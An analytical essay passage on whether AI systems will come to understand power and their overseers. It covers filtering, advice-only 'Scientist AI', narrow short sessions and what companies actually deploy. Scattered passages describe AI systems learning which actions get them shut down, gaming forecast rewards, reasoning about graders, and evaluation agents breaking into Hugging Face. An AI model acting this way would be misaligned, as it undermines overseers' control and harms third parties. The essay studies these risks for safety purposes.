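Carlsmith worried that a system might infer a strategically important fact from harmless-looking information. Experiments have since shown that language models can recover unstated facts, at least in simple cases. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers gave a model extra training on documents that listed only the distances between an unnamed city and known cities. The model could then identify the city as Paris and use that fact to answer other questions, without seeing any examples in its prompt or writing out its reasoning.

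The distances are enough to identify the city, even though no document names it. Paris is about 5,800 km from New York, 9,700 km from Tokyo and 4,700 km from Lagos. Each distance places the unnamed city somewhere on a circle around the known one, and three circles usually meet at a single point. In another experiment, each training document recorded one toss of a coin, and after training the model could identify whether the coin was biased.

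This kind of inference was unreliable, particularly for smaller models and complicated patterns. The researchers had also not removed the model's knowledge of geography, which it needed to recognise Paris. So a filter might work if it removed a fact together with everything needed to infer it. For facts about overseers, the filter would have to remove a good deal of common sense about people.

A system can also draw inferences from what it sees at work. Suppose a purchasing system has never read that people can stop AI systems, but it can see the records of 50 earlier sessions. In 10 of them, the system spent more than $500 without asking, and 8 of those ended early, compared with 1 of the other 40. From this, the system can easily learn that unapproved spending gets a session stopped. It would still have to work out that the owner stops the sessions, and what would happen if she couldn't.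 The owner could hide the records, but then the system couldn't use them to see which mills deliver on time.

### Understanding without pursuing anything

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested building "tool AI", which would work out the results of possible actions and show them to people without acting on them, much as a map application suggests routes. Carlsmith cites the idea but argues that a system that only gives advice may still benefit from planning, for example when choosing which data to gather and which lines of reasoning to follow.

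The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues made a more detailed proposal in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would learn to explain what it observes and estimate how likely statements are to be true, whereas an agent learns to choose actions that bring about some outcome. One part would generate theories about the world, and another would use them to answer questions. The system could help people do scientific research, check the actions that agents propose, and build more capable AI safely. In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to develop it.

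Scientist AI could understand power very well, since forecasting an election or a merger requires knowing what donors, voters and boards can do to each other. It would still lack strategic awareness in Carlsmith's sense because it makes no plans. Filtering, by contrast, leaves a system able to plan but removes the knowledge it would need.

A system that only makes forecasts can still affect the world, because people act on them. Suppose the kitchenware company asks whether its grinder will sell 8,000 units in a year. If the system answers yes and the launch goes ahead, it has a 70 percent chance of being right, but if it answers no, head office cancels the launch and the forecast is certain to come true. Rewarding the system for correct forecasts would therefore teach it to discourage launches.

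Bengio and colleagues suggest precautions against this. Developers could train the system on a fixed objective that doesn't depend on its interactions with the real world, for instance by scoring it only on events that have already happened. They could also ask it only counterfactual questions, such as how many grinders would sell if nobody ever saw the forecast. The second precaution resembles Drexler's proposal to judge advice as though the client will accept it.

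The bigger difficulty is that anyone can turn a good forecaster into a planner by adding a program that lists plans and carries out the one with the best forecast, much as in Carlsmith's company of four systems. Removing goals from the model therefore works only if people also limit what they connect it to.

Using Scientist AI to check an agent raises a different problem. Scientist AI would estimate the chance that a proposed action causes harm, and software would block the action if that chance were above a set limit. This gives the overseer a good model of power but doesn't stop the agent from developing one too.

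Developers could instead leave a system's goals and knowledge in place and train it not to consider certain plans. Carlsmith imagined a system that runs an electricity grid and, because of a flaw in its objectives, plans to supply only one of two towns. It knows that power-seeking would help but never considers plans that involve it. Training might produce this habit, since developers will penalise any power-seeking they see. Carlsmith called it "a delicate dance", because the system has to keep ignoring plans that it could recognise as useful. Garfinkel compared it to the way people rarely consider murder. Carlsmith answered that murder usually wouldn't serve people's aims anyway, and that he would expect them to consider it much more often where it did.

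### Narrow prompts, short sessions and no memory

Restriction is most likely to work when the job is narrow. Carlsmith allows that a system with broad abilities may plan strategically only on a narrow set of inputs, so a general model could know a great deal about power and use none of that knowledge in its work.

Suppose the bakery's owner starts a new session each morning. She gives the system the addresses of two mills, an order for 1,000 sacks and a price limit of $10, and she ends the session once it has placed the order. The system keeps no memory. Its plan has to cover only a few emails, and knowing that the owner could replace it wouldn't help it get flour for $10. Carlsmith also thinks it is easier to control which abilities a system gains if it doesn't learn on the job.

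Short sessions rule out many schemes that need time, such as slowly making the owner dependent on the system, but they protect less than they seem to because every session runs the same model. Suppose a scheme needs the same small step on 20 mornings. If each session independently had a 50 percent chance of taking it, all 20 would do so about once in a million tries. But copies of one model that get nearly the same prompt don't choose independently, so a model inclined to take the step might take it every morning without remembering having done so before. Old emails in the mailbox can also serve as a memory.

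A narrow prompt does not guarantee narrow reasoning either. Several models recognised Vending-Bench as a simulation although it gave them the role of an ordinary business agent, and o3 reasoned more about graders as its training on outcomes continued. Myopic training would reduce the reward for using such reasoning in longer schemes. A session of five emails also gives a system far fewer clues about its situation than Vending-Bench, which runs for thousands of messages.

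To check whether the restriction works, the owner could use the same kind of test as for the grinder launch. She could tell the system in some sessions that she will replace it next week and in others that she will keep it for years, and see whether it bargains or reports to her differently.

The bakery loses little under this arrangement because the owner does the strategic thinking when she sets the price limit. The arrangement works much less well for open-ended tasks. A system that forgets everything overnight can't take into account a supplier's late delivery or a customer who is still angry, and Opus 4.8's results in Vending-Bench suggest that losing information can cost a lot of money. A manager could write down what matters each evening and add it to the next day's prompt. But for the launch of the coffee grinder, those notes would soon cover the rival, the factory, the budget and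 the mood at head office, so the prompt would no longer be narrow.

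## What buyers and developers choose

The bakery's owner loses little by keeping a purchasing system's job narrow, but she may still buy a system with broader abilities. The economic form of the argument is only that strategically aware systems may be the cheapest or best way to get the work done. In Carlsmith's example, people buy flammable tables because the wood is cheap, though nobody wants them to burn. The owner may likewise buy a model that understands power even if she has no use for that understanding.

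### Why general models are the cheap material

Training costs favour general models. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates this with invented figures, in reply to Drexler's picture of many narrower services. Suppose it costs $1 trillion to train a system for a single task, such as translation or driving, and $999 billion to train a general model, plus $1 billion to adapt it to each task. Both approaches cost the same for one task. For ten tasks, separate systems cost $10 trillion and the adapted general model costs $1.009 trillion.

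The essay predicts that most important AI products will be adapted from a few general models, and warns that a problem in one of those models may carry over to the products built on it. Knowledge carries over too, so a bakery that buys an adapted model also gets most of what the general model learned about bosses and shutdowns, without asking for it. A developer that wanted to leave this knowledge out from the start would have to train another general model and recover the cost from the customers who want it left out.

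Running costs, however, favor narrower models, because general ones are more expensive to use. The essay therefore predicts that developers will shrink a model after adapting it, as far as the task allows. Translation might need far less computing than a chief executive's job, where the essay suggests extreme generality may be worth paying for. If this is right, narrow systems will save companies money mainly on work that doesn't need strategic awareness.

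### Who makes the decisions

Buyers may also want systems that act by themselves. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues against the advice-only "tool AI" that Karnofsky suggested. A person who approves every decision slows the system down, as people handling funders and staff would slow an automated laboratory. That person may also make the decisions worse. In "advanced chess", where people play with help from programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. From about 2007, according to Branwen, players increasingly won by exploiting human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong move.

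Branwen also expects agents to be more intelligent than tools. A system that chooses which data to learn from, how long to compute and which experiments to run can learn faster than one that cannot make these choices. An agent can also restrict itself to answering questions, so it should never do worse than a tool, provided it has had enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

According to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on AI risk, AI labs are trying to build agents because it makes business sense and their users want it.

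This is a good argument for autonomy, but a system can act alone without knowing anything about power. Chess programs that no longer needed grandmasters' help modelled only the board. The argument supports expecting strategic awareness only where the person being replaced was supplying it. If the bakery removes a clerk who approves every flour order under $10 a sack, its orders just go through faster. But if the kitchenware company removes the manager who compares plans for its coffee grinder, something else has to predict what the rival and head office will do.

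Drexler expected the market to reward focused services. Activity that doesn't contribute to the task wastes resources, so developers who optimise a system hard should remove it. He thought commercial and military competition did not in themselves require self-directed agents. He also expected senior decision-makers to keep strategic choices for themselves, because delegating more of them would bring growing risks and shrinking benefits.

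As Carlsmith pointed out, many of Drexler's arguments concern agents that improve themselves or pursue unbounded goals, and a company can buy a strategically aware planner that does neither. Some customers also want open-ended planning rather than a particular service. An investor who tells a system to make as much money as it legally can is one example, and Drexler acknowledged that money-maximisers would present particularly difficult problems. His point about efficiency also depends on someone building the more efficient model. A general model that uses only a tenth of its knowledge on a task is still the better buy if nobody has built a more efficient one.

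### What companies deployed in 2025

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams that build agents and surveyed many more builders between April and November 2025. Their main survey results cover 86 systems that were in use or on trial. Most teams severely limited what their agents did but ran them on a powerful general model.

| What teams did | How many | What it narrows |
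|---|---|---|
| Let the agent take at most 10 steps before a person intervenes | 68% of 60 surveyed systems | The job |
| Set the sequence of tasks in advance | 16 of 20 teams | The job |
| Used a closed model, mostly the leading ones of the time | 17 of 20 teams | Nothing |
| Used a model without further training | 14 of 20 teams | Nothing |
| Trained a model further on examples, always or sometimes | 5 of 20 teams | Little, since this mostly adds skills |

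One team's agent helps clinicians get insurers to approve treatment. It always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks. People set the order and the aims, and the agent works out how to do each part. Only one team let its agent explore freely, in an isolated environment where automatic checks tested the results.

The teams had practical reasons for not training the model further. They tried the most powerful models they could get and kept whichever worked best. Running these models cost very little compared with the experts whose time the agents saved. Extra training took a lot of work, and teams had to repeat it when a new version of the model came out. So a system that handles insurance forms in ten steps may run on a model that could also explain how a hospital board removes its director.

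The sample leans towards the researchers' networks, and the interviewed teams were mostly in the Americas. But *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found much the same among 30 prominent products. Nearly all relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Agents for businesses tended to have a narrower range of actions. For example, agents built with software from the marketing company HubSpot use OpenAI's models but work mainly inside the customer's databases and tools.

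Staufer and colleagues also found business products whose agents can run without any human involvement once a customer has set them up, for example whenever an email arrives. This is compatible with the short step limits Pan and colleagues found, because an unsupervised agent doesn't necessarily have an open-ended job. An agent that files an email may need no approval and still finish in four steps.

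The index can't show that narrow agents are losing in the market, because Staufer and colleagues deliberately left out products that serve only one field, such as legal analysis. In a mid-2025 McKinsey survey they cite, 62 percent of 1,993 companies were at least experimenting with agents, but experimenting with an agent involves much less delegation than letting it run a business.

Spending figures are much larger and even less specific. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (2026) reports that Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026 and Alphabet up to $205 billion. Much of this pays for data centres, which can run narrow models as well as general ones.

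### Will the limits last?

*The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) attributes the limits on deployed agents to the unreliability of current models. If that is the main reason, the limits should loosen as models become more reliable. A system that gets each step right 95 percent of the time completes ten steps without a mistake about 60 percent of the time. If it made a tenth as many mistakes, it could take 100 steps with about the same chance of success.

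Pan and colleagues think that human involvement could instead last as a deliberate design principle. Their data can't settle this, because they stop in November 2025 and models have improved a great deal since. Epoch AI's tests a year later give their view some support, because even the strongest models fell short of the standard Epoch AI sets for its own employees.

If the limits loosen, agents will start to make the choices that people now make between steps, such as which supplier to drop or which plan to fund. Companies can bring this about by giving the model they already have a longer job, without buying a more knowledgeable one, so the narrowness that Pan and colleagues found is easy to undo. It would be much harder to undo if the model had never learned the relevant facts.

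### Small specialised models

Narrower models could still win on price. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak and colleagues, 2025) argues that most of the work agents use language models for is repetitive and limited, such as extracting a date or filling in a form. The paper defines a small model as one that can run on an ordinary consumer device, which in 2025 meant roughly fewer than 10 billion parameters. Running a model with 7 billion parameters costs 10 to 30 times less than running one with 70 to 175 billion.

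They also describe how a company could switch from a large model to small ones. It would record its agent's requests, remove private information, group similar requests, and train a small model on each group. They suggest that 10,000 to 100,000 examples would be enough. A company that uses its agent more would have more data for training the replacements.

Suppose an agent sends 100 requests to a large model for each job, at 10 cents a request, for a total of $10. If a small model that costs a twentieth as much can handle 90 of the requests, the job costs $1.45, which is a strong incentive for a company with millions of jobs to use one. But the ten requests that still go to the large model are probably the ones where the agent decides what to do next. In the grinder launch, the large model would still be used to reason about the rival, while small models read the invoices. Belcak and colleagues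 recommend large models where general reasoning is essential, and *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) reserves them for cases such as complex reasoning and safety-critical judgement.

*How and why to read Drexler on AI* summarises Drexler's later, bolder view that coordinated small models could outcompete large ones, though still only on narrow tasks.

Small models don't necessarily lack knowledge of power, either. O'Brien and colleagues trained models without text on dangerous biology, and these models, which were small by this standard, kept their general knowledge. Ordinary training text includes plenty about bosses, bribes and elections, though a small model may use that knowledge less well than a large one.

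Belcak and colleagues work for the chip company Nvidia, and some of their evidence comes from Nvidia's own small models. They concede that it is harder to keep the computers running a specialised model busy, and that the industry has already invested heavily in serving large models from central data centres. Pan and colleagues found some movement in the direction Belcak and colleagues favour. Of the deployed systems whose builders answered the question, 59 percent used more than one model, and one interviewed team sent simple work to smaller models to save money.

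Buyers who care about price can also choose a cheaper general model. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) describes a congressional report that found American companies were adopting Chinese models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise. Its examples include Airbnb and DoorDash.

### Lawsuits, access and withheld models

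Companies also have reasons to avoid strategically aware systems. Carlsmith mentions that such systems are dangerous and might deserve moral concern, though he doubts that all developers would give these reasons equal weight. Lawsuits could give companies a financial reason. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California sued OpenAI in November, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

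Suppose a developer would earn $2 million a year less from a narrowed agent than from a general one, and the general one carries a 1 percent yearly chance of a $100 million judgment. The expected loss is $1 million a year, so the general agent is still more profitable. At 3 percent, the expected loss is $3 million and the narrowed agent is more profitable, unless the developer can reduce the risk more cheaply by isolating the general one properly. Developers are liable for what a system does, and they can often change that without changing what the system knows.

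Customers have even less control over what a system knows. Staufer and colleagues point out that a business that sets up an agent on another company's platform can't inspect how the underlying model behaves, while the platform's owner can't anticipate every use. A worried customer can withhold tools or require approval for each payment, but both narrow the agent's job.

Access tiers, such as Anthropic's separate releases of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, also leave the model unchanged.

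A developer could go further and not sell its strongest models. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that many employees at both companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. Staff are debating whether to keep future ones for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back.

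Internal use would keep these models away from the public, but it wouldn't limit what they understand. It might even make knowledge of their overseers more useful. A model that helps run an AI company's research works for the people who test it, retrain it and can shut it down, so its work includes predicting their reactions.

### What would count against the economic argument

The argument would be in doubt if buyers chose deliberately narrowed systems over general ones for open-ended work. Suppose a developer sold an agent trained without any text about how companies test, replace and shut down AI systems. Suppose also that kitchenware companies chose it to run their launches, at a price similar to that of a general agent, and kept renewing their contracts. This would count against the argument only if the agent made the strategic decisions itself, because a limited system with a manager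 who supplies the strategy is roughly what companies already buy. Somebody would also have to check that the narrowing had worked.

Small models' success at routine work such as processing invoices wouldn't count against the economic argument, however much of that work they did. If a law required companies to use narrowed agents, their spread would show that governments can overcome the incentive to use broader ones, but that incentive might still be strong. Opus 4.8's lower earnings in Vending-Bench don't support the economic argument, because nobody had tried to narrow that model's understanding.

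There is no market evidence of this kind yet in either direction. Pan and colleagues describe teams comparing general models with one another, and sometimes with versions trained further for a task, but never with a model that lacked strategic knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues, among others, have built filtered models for research, and nobody has offered one to a company as an agent to run part of its business.
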